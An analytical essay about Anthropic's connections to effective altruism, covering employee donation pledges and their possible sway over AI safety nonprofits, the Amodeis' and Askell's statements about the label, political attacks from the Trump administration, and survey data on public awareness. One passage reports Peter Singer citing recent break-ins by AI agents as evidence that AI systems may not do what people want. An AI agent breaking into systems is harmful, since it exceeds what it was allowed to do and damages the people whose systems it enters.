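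The match makes participation even weaker evidence that an employee is an effective altruist. Someone who would never have given $10,000 to charity may well do so if the company adds $30,000, and the tax deduction further reduces the cost. Half of the 5,300 employees AP reported is about 2,650 people, probably far more than would call themselves effective altruists, given that Amanda Askell did not find the movement to be a theme of the company.

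The employees' choice of charities would be more informative about their views than the amount they give. If most of their money went to GiveWell's recommended charities, farm animal welfare and AI safety, that would be strong evidence that they share the movement's ideas, because few other groups of donors favour that combination. It would not show whether they call themselves effective altruists.

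As students, Amodei and Kaplan were already interested in comparing charities by their results, and a donor who still thinks that way will probably give much as an effective altruist would. But in 2010 Amodei overruled a cost estimate because he could not check every step, and the causes a billionaire can fund are much harder to check than vaccine deliveries.

### Safety groups that live on Anthropic money

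Some effective altruists fear that these donations will weaken the organisations meant to monitor Anthropic. Many of the non-profits that test AI models, study their dangers or propose regulations already depend on a few donors. If Anthropic's employees become their largest donors, these groups may hesitate to conclude that Anthropic should be forced to slow down.

The sums are large enough for this to happen quickly. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving devoted nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 to long-term and existential risk, most of it for AI safety. If 5% of the $76 billion in employee pledges and matches went to AI safety, spread evenly over ten years, that would be $380 million a year, or 44% of the combined total with Coefficient Giving's $490 million. The 5% is invented, but it does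 not seem high for people who work at a company founded on worries about AI.

Donations from Anthropic employees could influence charities without anyone making threats. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company at the front of the field does more good than harm, or they would work elsewhere. They will therefore tend to prefer charities whose research helps companies build AI more safely over those that want the companies to stop. After some years, the charities they prefer will have more staff, better-known researchers and more influence on policy. A director deciding whether to publish a harsh report about the company will also know that its employees' donations help pay the charity's salaries.

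Donors are funding what they believe in, as the common reply goes, but the groups they fund may still find it hard to criticize Anthropic. When a drug company pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs, the institute would find it hard to publish an unfavorable result, which is a problem even if the drugs work and every researcher is honest. A better reply is that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another. Some dislike the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a few may well give to the company's fiercest critics. A financial tie also doesn't always prevent criticism, since Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, has called on the company to slow down. Still, a few dissenting donors would not protect the critics if most of the money went elsewhere.

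Other funders could reduce the problem. Governments now pay for their own AI safety institutes, and large foundations with no particular link to effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to support work on AI. They seem unlikely to keep up with a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Jacobin complains more broadly that money for AI safety mostly sustains a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It also argues that the problem can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. That argument is weak, because the valuation reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI, not spending on AI safety. The complaint about the community is harder to dismiss. Nobody can measure whether a safety group has made a catastrophe less likely, so donors have to rely on experts, many of whom work at Anthropic or at groups that its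 employees may fund.

If a donor-advised fund keeps its Anthropic shares, the amount it can grant will rise and fall with the share price. A safety group that persuaded a government to restrict Anthropic could therefore reduce its own future funding, even if its donors supported its work. The fund could avoid most of this problem by selling the shares soon after the lock-up ends and investing the money more widely.

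Proposed safeguards include conflict-of-interest rules for grantmakers and a requirement that safety groups raise money from varied sources. Groups could also publish what share of their income comes from people with Anthropic stock, so readers could consider it when judging their reports. Large gifts paid all at once would also help, because a donor who disliked a report could not take the money back. These gifts would still go to groups the donors already liked, unless the donors let people without Anthropic stock choose the recipients.

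One effective altruist who raised this concern also proposed a test. If the concern is justified, then within five years money from Anthropic stock should make up more than about 40% of non-profit funding for AI safety, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should have grown more slowly than the rest. The share of funding would be fairly easy to measure if groups disclosed it. Slow growth would be harder to interpret, because donors might also avoid a group that argued poorly or achieved little.

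## What Anthropic's leaders have said about effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have said very little in public about effective altruism, considering how much money and how many careers connect the company to the movement. Journalists repeatedly quote one remark by Dario Amodei, from 2023, and two by his sister Daniela, from 2025 and 2026. Another comes from Amanda Askell, who is a philosopher at the company, not an executive. All four remarks are very short, so small differences in wording matter more than usual.

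The siblings had earlier spoken quite freely about GiveWell, one of the movement's founding institutions. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 interview, some months before FTX collapsed, Daniela said the two of them had "always had this special bond around really wanting to make the world better" and called her brother a very early GiveWell fan. She didn't name the movement in either remark, and a fan of GiveWell need not be an effective altruist, but she showed no sign of wanting to play down the tie.

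### Dario Amodei on a podcast in 2023

Dario Amodei discussed effective altruism on The New York Times' technology podcast Hard Fork on 21 July 2023, in the episode *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety*. According to Shultz's paraphrase, Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist, but he described himself as "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

In this answer, he addresses whether he identifies with effective altruism and what he thinks of its ideas, but not his ties to the movement. The answer is almost conclusive evidence that he did not consider himself an effective altruist in 2023, but not that he never had. He may never have used the label, or he may have dropped it after the fraud at FTX came to light, eight months before he gave this answer. The guest post and the pledge don't show which is true, because both predate the movement's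 name.

Amodei conceded more than he had to about the movement's ideas. "Very sympathetic" is a warm phrase for a chief executive to use about a movement whose most famous donor was awaiting trial. He did not specify which ideas he meant, at least in the words Shultz quotes. The answer could truthfully come from someone who compares charities by their results but distrusts long arguments about the far future, as Amodei's other remarks suggest he does, or from someone who accepted everything about the movement except its name.

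### Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell in Wired

Daniela Amodei was less friendly to effective altruism in an interview that Wired published in March 2025. She began, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," then added, "I don't identify with that terminology," and ended, "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term." *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, an EA Forum post of 30 March, reproduces the passage.

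Wired introduced this answer with "Ask Daniela about it" and did not print the question. Just before the quotation, the article mentioned that many of Anthropic's early investors had links to the movement. She answered fairly directly if the reporter asked whether she was an effective altruist, but if he asked how the movement was connected to the company, she talked about herself and the term instead.

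Her first sentence is literally true, since her husband is much more of an expert. If she meant that she knew little about the movement, that is more doubtful, because the couple's 2017 wedding website defined effective altruism correctly and said they were both excited about it. Fortune (2025) had also reported the month before the Wired interview that Karnofsky now worked at Anthropic, so readers could easily learn how close she was to one of the movement's leading figures.

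In the second sentence, Daniela rejected the terminology, which is narrower than rejecting the beliefs. But unlike her brother, she did not say she was sympathetic to the ideas.

The term "effective altruism" was still in use in March 2025, including by someone with formal authority over Anthropic. Zach Robinson, chief executive of the movement's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the trustees with the power to elect the company's directors. But many people who agreed with the movement had become reluctant to use its name after FTX, and her impression that the term was outdated was more reasonable then than it would be now. In November 2026, after several difficult years, Robinson told the news agency AFP, "We're on an up right now," pointing to attendance at a conference in New York the month before. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Shultz, who dislikes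 the movement, also notes that The Economist had recently put it on its cover.

"I definitely have met people here who are effective altruists," Askell said of the company in the same article, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything." Her claim that it is not a theme is harder to test than her claim that she has met effective altruists there, because she did not explain what would make something a theme.

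Askell may well be right if a theme is something the company officially names and discusses. For example, Anthropic has asked job applicants whether they would accept losing the value of their stock if the company held back models because it could not guarantee the models' safety. That question is about the company's mission, not the movement. Her claim is weaker if a theme can also be a way of thinking. The first of the company's published values commits it to decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". Most effective altruists would gladly endorse that goal, and longtermists would particularly like its emphasis on the long run. But many companies claim to serve humanity, so the wording alone is not enough to trace the value to the movement.

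### The political comparison in Time

Daniela Amodei gave a different answer a year later to Time magazine, which published the article online on 11 March 2026 and in its print issue of 6 April. She probably spoke to the reporters in February or early March, because they spent three days interviewing people at Anthropic's headquarters a few weeks before they wrote the article.

She compared the relationship to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don't have a political affiliation". She was probably talking about herself and her brother, because Time printed the quote directly after observing that the two had never publicly embraced the label, though she may have meant the whole company.

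A voter might want higher taxes on carbon and more nature reserves, as the Greens do, without ever joining the Green Party or voting for it. It would be misleading to call this voter a Green or to say that the voter had nothing in common with the Greens. Daniela Amodei was claiming that she similarly shared some of effective altruism's ideas without belonging to the movement.

But effective altruism, unlike a political party, has no list of members and no leader who speaks for it, so there is no membership to refuse. The nearest thing to joining is probably the Giving What We Can pledge, which Dario Amodei signed. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit and attended the New York conference, told AFP that effective altruism is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If he is right, it is normal to take part while agreeing only partly and not using the label,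 and the people she described are already close to being effective altruists. However, members of any movement have a reason to define it broadly, and someone who does not want to belong can reasonably define it differently.

"Affiliation" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person considers themselves part of a group, which she denied, or that they have practical connections with it. She clearly had such connections. Both siblings began donating through GiveWell in their twenties, and her husband is one of its founders.

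### Statements and reports in November 2026

The New York Times published a long profile of Dario Amodei on 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he declined to be interviewed for the profile. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

The profile added a recollection from Nathan Avery, a friend from Amodei's student days, who remembered him seriously discussing how many chickens' lives would equal one human life. Amodei entered the California Institute of Technology in 2001, and 凤凰网 places the conversation in that period, about six years before GiveWell existed. If Avery remembers correctly, Amodei was making the kind of comparison that effective altruists make well before he met any of them. This would support his sister's account of an overlap in ideas, because he would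 not have needed to join the movement to agree with it. But Avery was recalling a conversation from about 25 years earlier, and students discuss many ideas that they don't go on to believe.

AFP reported on the movement four days after the profile appeared. The South African broadcaster eNCA republished the report as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The report describes Amodei as a key figure in effective altruism's early days who "now distances himself from the movement". The photo caption makes the stronger claim that he denies "any link". Neither passage quotes him or gives a date for such a denial.

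The caption probably overstates both Amodei's role in the movement and his denial of ties to it. He was an early donor and an early signatory of the pledge, but he founded none of the movement's organisations, so "key figure" is generous. No published quotation shows him denying all ties, which would be a much stronger claim than the one he made in 2023 and a false one, since he once advised Open Philanthropy. Whoever wrote the caption most likely changed the meaning of "distances himself" by shortening it.

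Other paraphrases also make his and his sister's denials sound much stronger than they were. 凤凰网 writes that he has publicly clarified that he is not an effective altruist and merely agrees with some of the movement's ideas. If this refers to the podcast, it weakens "very sympathetic to a lot of it" to agreement with "some" of it, perhaps in translation. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* (2026) says Daniela's answer to Wired suggested that she was "only dimly aware" of the movement. Her phrase "not the expert" could be read that way, but she did not say it.

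At the Nasdaq on the morning of the listing, Daniela Amodei joked, "Anthropic is an unusual company. Some might say weird," and added that many people had. Nolan reports that she attributed this mainly to the company's "safety-first" culture. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The statement does not mention effective altruism, although Nolan's article is partly about effective altruists at the company.

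Anthropic can apparently describe its purpose without the movement's vocabulary, even when expressing beliefs that effective altruists share. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Effective altruists have used those words for years, but so have computer scientists and governments with no connection to the movement.

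### The claim that Anthropic is not an effective altruist company

No executive appears to have explicitly denied that Anthropic is an effective altruist company. Dario Amodei's denial was about himself, and Daniela's answers were about herself, the term, and perhaps Dario as well. Askell came closest with "not a theme", but that is weaker than a denial, and she is not an executive.

The founders' statements about their own identities do not establish what kind of company Anthropic is. A company's founders could reject the label while its rules, staff and donations all reflected the movement's ideas. Seven committed effective altruists could also run an ordinary software company to give away the profits.

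The New Yorker wrote in February 2026 that after Bankman-Fried's imprisonment, Anthropic's leadership "began to pretend that effective altruism did not exist". This is the reporter's description of the leaders' behavior, not a statement by any of them. As support, he described an early visit when he met the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who was wearing a T-shirt with an effective altruism logo. The press officer accompanying the reporter quickly messaged a colleague in dismay. The incident suggests that the press office did not want the magazine to link the company with that logo, but it also shows that a well-known employee felt free to wear it to work.

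In the same article, the reporter himself says much more plainly that Anthropic has departed from the movement, writing that no orthodox effective altruist would work at a laboratory that pushed the boundaries of what AI can do. This is hard to accept, because nobody in effective altruism has the authority to decide what is orthodox, and some Anthropic employees call themselves effective altruists. Many others in the movement think these employees are making a serious mistake, but that is a disagreement among effective altruists about what does the most good.

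The following table lists each statement next to the relevant facts. The three sentences from Wired have separate rows because they are about different things.

| Speaker, setting and date | Words | What the statement concerns | Documented facts that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Hard Fork, 21 July 2023 | Not an effective altruist (paraphrase), but "very sympathetic to a lot of it" | Personal identity and shared ideas | GiveWell guest post; 43rd signatory of the pledge; adviser to Open Philanthropy |
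| Daniela Amodei, Wired, March 2025 | "not the expert" | Her knowledge, and indirectly her past ties | Wedding website; marriage to Karnofsky |
| The same | "I don't identify with that terminology" | Personal identity | The website expressed excitement about the movement but did not call her an effective altruist |
| The same | "a bit of an outdated term" | The label itself | The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then an Anthropic trustee |
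| Amanda Askell, Wired, March 2025 | "not a theme of the organization" | The company's character | Many early staff came from the movement; its ideas resemble the first company value |
| Daniela Amodei, Time, 11 March 2026 | Overlap "in some ways" without an affiliation | Personal identity and shared ideas | Early donations through GiveWell; the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth |
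| Spokesperson, Fortune, 28 November 2026 | "a race to the top on safety" | The company's character, with no mention of the movement | Concern about catastrophic AI risk, which effective altruists share |

The leaders do not deny any particular tie in these statements. They have neither disputed nor explained the pledge, the shared house, the early investors or the trustees' backgrounds. "Past ties" are therefore almost absent from the table, although they make up most of Anthropic's documented connection to the movement.

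### Changes in wording from 2023 to 2026

Throughout these statements, both siblings have refused the effective altruist label without rejecting the movement's ideas as a whole.

They have varied in how much agreement they admit. Dario Amodei admitted a lot in 2023. Daniela admitted none in 2025 and some in 2026. Her comparison with politics is warmer than her answer to Wired, and in it she did not repeat her claims that the term was outdated and that she was no expert. But "in some ways" is still more reserved than her brother's "a lot of it". If the siblings have shared a position all along, she moved back towards his 2023 answer.

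Dario and Daniela may not share a position. Dario was the one who found GiveWell, wrote the guest post and signed the pledge as a student, so he may like the movement's ideas more than his sister does. Only Daniela's answers show a change, between two given about a year apart, and the two magazines may have asked her different questions. She may have held the same view both times and expressed it better the second time. Dario, the chief executive, seems to have said nothing new and quotable on the subject since 2023, so reports that he "now" distances himself may rest on an answer more than three years old.

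In published interviews, neither of them appears to have said whether they ever considered themselves an effective altruist or, if so, when and why they stopped. Both have described only what they thought of the label at the time.

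## Why Anthropic keeps its distance from the effective-altruist label

Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has explained at any length why they decline the label, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. The label may do too much harm to the company's reputation or political goodwill. It may be inappropriate for a company that sells to all kinds of customers and hires all kinds of people to adopt a movement's name. Or the leaders may be telling the truth when they say they don't identify as effective altruists.

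These explanations could all be true, but each would leave different evidence. If the Amodeis avoid the label because it has become a liability, they probably spoke more warmly about it before then, and may still do so in private. If they avoid it because the company's customers and staff are varied, they should avoid the names of other movements just as carefully, including popular ones, but feel free to discuss their own beliefs. If they just don't identify with effective altruism, they should say so in private as well as in public, and would have said so before any scandal.

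### The damage from FTX

Before November 2022, the effective-altruist label probably did Anthropic little harm, and it may have helped with investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. FTX collapsed that month. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda, use money belonging to the exchange's customers, and about $8 billion was missing. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence.

Bankman-Fried was especially hard for effective altruists to disown because he had followed their career advice. MacAskill had encouraged the young Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, treats the fraud as a product of the philosophy, since MacAskill had argued that people could work for immoral organisations if they gave the money to good causes. Torres also accuses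 leading effective altruists of spreading a myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse. The argument for taking a job at a bank one disapproves of doesn't justify stealing customers' deposits, but someone who had heard of effective altruism only through Bankman-Fried would be unlikely to draw that distinction.

The movement had grown steadily until 2022, when the collapse damaged it badly, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA. The fraud also continues to attract attention. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) notes that Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about the fraud, on the day Anthropic listed its shares. Jacobin reports that Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, Alameda's convicted former chief executive, despite considerable uproar.

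Anthropic had its own reason to worry, because FTX had supplied most of its early money. Its leaders would have reminded people of that connection if they had called themselves effective altruists in 2023.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

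Two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman had strong ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of one of the movement's main organisations in Britain. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the dismissal on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley came to believe that effective altruists had tried to destroy a valuable company because they feared its product.

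The directors disputed this. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misled it, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The other two directors, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had no known roles in the movement, and Sutskever had compiled much of the evidence against Altman.

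The evidence therefore favours the directors' account, but it doesn't entirely rule out effective altruist motives. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to insist on an honest chief executive. Toner had also co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay Claude, and Altman had tried to push her off the board because of it.

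The suspicion lasted, whether or not it was fair. In a 2025 survey of the American public, the research organisation Rethink Priorities classed OpenAI as "EA-related", partly because some of its directors had reportedly acted on effective altruist principles. Reuters reported that during the crisis OpenAI's board had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to replace Altman and to consider merging the two companies, and that he declined. If he had called himself an effective altruist, the offer would have looked like proof of a plot.

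### Attacks from the Trump administration

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic in October 2025 without mentioning effective altruism. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was frightening politicians into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He also accused it of trying to introduce "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

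Dario Amodei answered in a statement that Anthropic published that month, and he did not mention effective altruism either. He wrote that Anthropic had hired both Republicans and Democrats, had former Trump officials on its advisory council, and had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. In reply to the charge about competitors, he pointed out that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, and that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. 404 Media thought he was trying to calm investors. The statement is the best evidence that he wants Anthropic to be seen as a company for everyone, though he was defending it against a charge of political bias rather than explaining his views on effective altruism.

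Effective altruism came up by name a few months later, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive stressed that the company had been the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. In an announcement on 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and wrote of its "defective altruism". An EA Forum post, *Department of War*, reproduces the announcement.

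Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over two terms of a military contract. They could have had the same dispute if Anthropic had no ties to effective altruism, since plenty of people outside the movement oppose autonomous weapons. The label gave Hegseth a way to present the dispute as a clash between American soldiers and a Silicon Valley ideology.

The attacks grew in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks called groups linked to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Gold (2026) also reported,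 in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

That month a memo about the movement also circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo lists both Amodei siblings among the people who built the movement's network and calls their ties, including Daniela's marriage, "The Anthropic knot".

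The ties are real, but the memo exaggerates the siblings' part in building the movement. The adviser also lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without directly connecting any of them to Dario Amodei. Readers are likely to make the connection themselves, so anyone publicly linked to effective altruism may have to answer for anything another effective altruist has proposed.

Curi and Caputo thought the campaign would worry investors before the listing, but the listing raised a record sum two months later, so investors can't have been very worried. They also reported that White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei, whom they considered "a little too weird". Officials who already disliked the company for its politics and its warnings about AI would probably have found another insult even if they had never heard of effective altruism.

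### Jacob Coxon's resignation

People can also use the label to discredit a warning, as happened to Jacob Coxon. The 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people should not underestimate the power of AI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. Its headline refers to three years at "the lab", but Coxon said he had spent three years at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic only that summer.

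In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon "was an EA" before he worked on AI and had timed his resignation for maximum effect, and was not an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The next year Coxon had received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, according to a research group's reading of the foundation's filings.

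The evidence for this is thin. Goertzel called the exact size of the grant "online gossip", and accepting a scholarship does not make someone an effective altruist. If Coxon was worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, readers may fairly want to know that his work there did not create the worry, but this does not show whether he is right. Goertzel conceded that Coxon was a capable researcher with heartfelt fears. He also reported that Coxon left two months before his equity vested, which makes it less likely that he was seeking attention.

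Anthropic's leaders also warn the public about AI. They want officials and customers to treat those warnings as the judgement of people who build the technology, and critics could dismiss the warnings more easily if they came from self-declared members of a movement. Even a committed effective altruist, who judges actions by their results, has a reason to avoid a label that makes people less likely to listen. The Amodeis' refusal to use it is therefore poor evidence of their private beliefs.

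### Critics on the left and elsewhere

The movement has critics besides Trump's allies. Torres, who calls it "a dangerous cult", writes that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" because Dario Amodei was among the first effective altruists, and expects the listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres may well be right about some of the employees' donations, but a founder's early involvement can't show what kind of organisation a company of several thousand people is.

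The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) is more careful, writing in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* that being an effective altruist is "not compulsory at Anthropic — but it probably helps". She cites Vendrov's recollection that an interviewer asked him whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity, and that he could not tell whether the job depended on his answer. If other applicants had the same experience, some of them may have promised money to causes they did not care about. Stock's main complaint is that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is also for the general good. For example, a billionaire who buys a mansion to impress other potential donors can call the purchase charity.

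In the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis traces the feud with the White House to the Pentagon's September post, although Hegseth had already used the insult in that post in February.

Scharpf, a development economist, objects that effective altruists claim credit for other people's work. Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer were running trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement had a name, and won a Nobel prize for that work in 2019. She also accuses technology companies of "moral laundering", citing Anthropic's founders, who promise to give away fortunes they earn from a product that the company's own prospectus describes as a possible threat to humanity.

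These critics disagree about what is wrong with effective altruism. The White House memo says effective altruists care too much about foreigners, while Gyauch-Lewis thinks the movement serves the rich. Anthropic could not satisfy both critics by changing its policies, but it can give them less to quote by saying little about the movement.

### The movement's replies

Effective altruists have responded to the attacks by trying to explain themselves better. Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He sees the attention as a chance to open up because people are curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no official spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

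Robinson also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health has received much more money for many years. That point is fair historically but less true today, since more than half of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety.

Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that a loud minority has come to represent the whole movement, and says that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. Peter Singer was more combative in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, a post on his newsletter published by Jamil (2026). Singer contrasts the lives saved by GiveWell's donors with the deaths he attributes to the administration's cuts in foreign aid. He adds that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might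 not do what people want, and that recent break-ins by AI agents have proved them right.

Masley (2026) argues in *3 thoughts on effective altruist communication* that people should be able to promote the movement's ideas without endorsing its organisations or members, just as he can recommend a philosopher's work without vouching for that philosopher's admirers. This view would suit the Amodeis, since it allows a person to use effective altruist reasoning every day without any obligation to the movement.

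### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Very few Americans know enough about effective altruism to hold the label against anyone. Rethink Priorities, which has close links to the movement, ran the latest large survey, questioning about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. While 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1% to 2% showed any real knowledge, and under 1% passed a stricter test.

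Surveys without such checks give much higher figures. In 2023 YouGov polled 1,000 people and reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a response on the EA Forum, called that figure exceptionally unlikely. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% had claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% were counted as knowing it after the most stringent checks.

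Among the few people who knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively. Singer relied on a similar finding when he wrote that the movement has majority support among people familiar with it. The 2025 percentages are rough, because 1% to 2% of 5,600 is only about 56 to 112 people. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower, at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This fits the idea that the scandal hurt the label, although people who follow financial news may also differ in other ways.

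The researchers then described effective altruism to everyone who had not heard of it, and 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. Democrats were more positive than Republicans (67% against 50%). Support had fallen slightly since the previous summer, most noticeably among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The description was favorable and mentioned AI only at the end, so these results don't show how people would react to the White House memo.

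So in early 2025 the label could hardly have driven away many of Anthropic's ordinary customers. But the people who matter most to the company are less typical. *Pulse 2024*, an earlier report by the same researchers, suggests that awareness of effective altruism could average over 10% at elite American universities and is probably also high among young people in Silicon Valley. Anthropic recruits from both groups. It also has to deal with officials, journalists and investors, who are more likely than most people to know about FTX and the OpenAI crisis. All these surveys predate the attacks of 2026, which must have made the name better known and may have made it less popular.

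### Weighing the explanations

Some of the troubles linked to the label came too late to explain the Amodeis' statements about it. Dario Amodei said he was not an effective altruist in July 2023, four months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Daniela Amodei spoke to Wired before Sacks's accusations and Hegseth's post. Of these troubles, only FTX's collapse came before all of their statements. After the collapse, Anthropic became more careful about what it said than about whom it worked with. It made Robinson a trustee within a year and hired Karnofsky in 2025 without announcing it. The press officer's dismay at Evan Hubinger's T-shirt fits this caution.

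Anthropic's wish to be a company for everyone explains less of this distance. It is a good reason for the company not to call itself effective altruist, but not for its leaders to reject the label personally. A chief executive can be openly Catholic without anyone thinking that the company is. Anthropic also does not avoid controversial ideas in general, as its prospectus shows. None of its leaders appears to have given this reason for their answers about effective altruism.

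There is decent evidence that Dario Amodei means what he says. His "very sympathetic" answer in 2023 was warmer than it needed to be to protect the company's reputation, and he has long been wary of arguments with many steps. Daniela Amodei's case is less clear, because she was excited about effective altruism in 2017 and called the term outdated after the FTX scandal. She may have changed her mind, or the scandal may have made her more cautious. Neither sibling has publicly named an effective altruist idea that they reject, and doing so would have made their position easier to believe.

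The most useful evidence would be letters or interviews from before November 2022 in which the founders accepted or refused the label, and any instructions Anthropic has given its staff about discussing it. If effective altruism becomes respectable again and the Amodeis still decline the label, the harm it could do them was probably not their main reason. The Economist put the movement on its cover in October 2026, weeks after the memo circulated in the White House, so for now the label is becoming more respectable in some places and more harmful in others.

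## How effective altruists and rationalists responded

Within weeks of the Wired article, effective altruists publicly objected that Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell had seemed to play down ties that anyone could look up. Few minded that Amodei did not call herself an effective altruist. Rationalists have also questioned Anthropic's honesty, but mostly about its promises on AI safety.

### The post of March 2025

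On 30 March 2025, an anonymous EA Forum user, burner2, published *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. The title echoes the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman, inviting readers to compare Anthropic's leaders with him. The post drew nearly 90 comments and about 300 karma.

The post's score does not show how many effective altruists agreed with it, because established users' votes count for more than newcomers' and people can vote for a post without agreeing with it. One commenter marked the post as insightful because of its documentation but disagreed with its conclusion. Another wished for a poll on whether the statements were lies, because the people commenting might not be typical, but nobody in the discussion ran one.

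Burner2 began with the ties, from Dario Amodei's pledge to the trustees' backgrounds, and called the connection large and obvious. Burner2 argued that the remarks in Wired made it seem slight, and that because anyone could check the facts, the evasion looked bad and probably didn't help the company. It also made burner2 trust Anthropic's leaders less to be honest "when the stakes are higher". Burner2 didn't ask them to adopt the label, and would have accepted it if they had said, for example, that many people at Anthropic are motivated by the movement's principles.

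The last step, from a complaint about an interview to a worry about AI safety, is the hardest to defend. Someone who gives a guarded answer about her social circle will not necessarily misreport safety test results, which would be a far more serious deception. But she could have the same motive in both cases, protecting the company's reputation, and outsiders would find the test results much harder to check.

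### Old ties and new identities

Lorenzo Buonanno wrote the fullest defence of Anthropic in the discussion. He thought critics were confusing membership of a social community with the wish to do good. Amodei and Askell had said only that they did not identify with the community or that it was not a theme of the company, and neither had denied wanting to help people.

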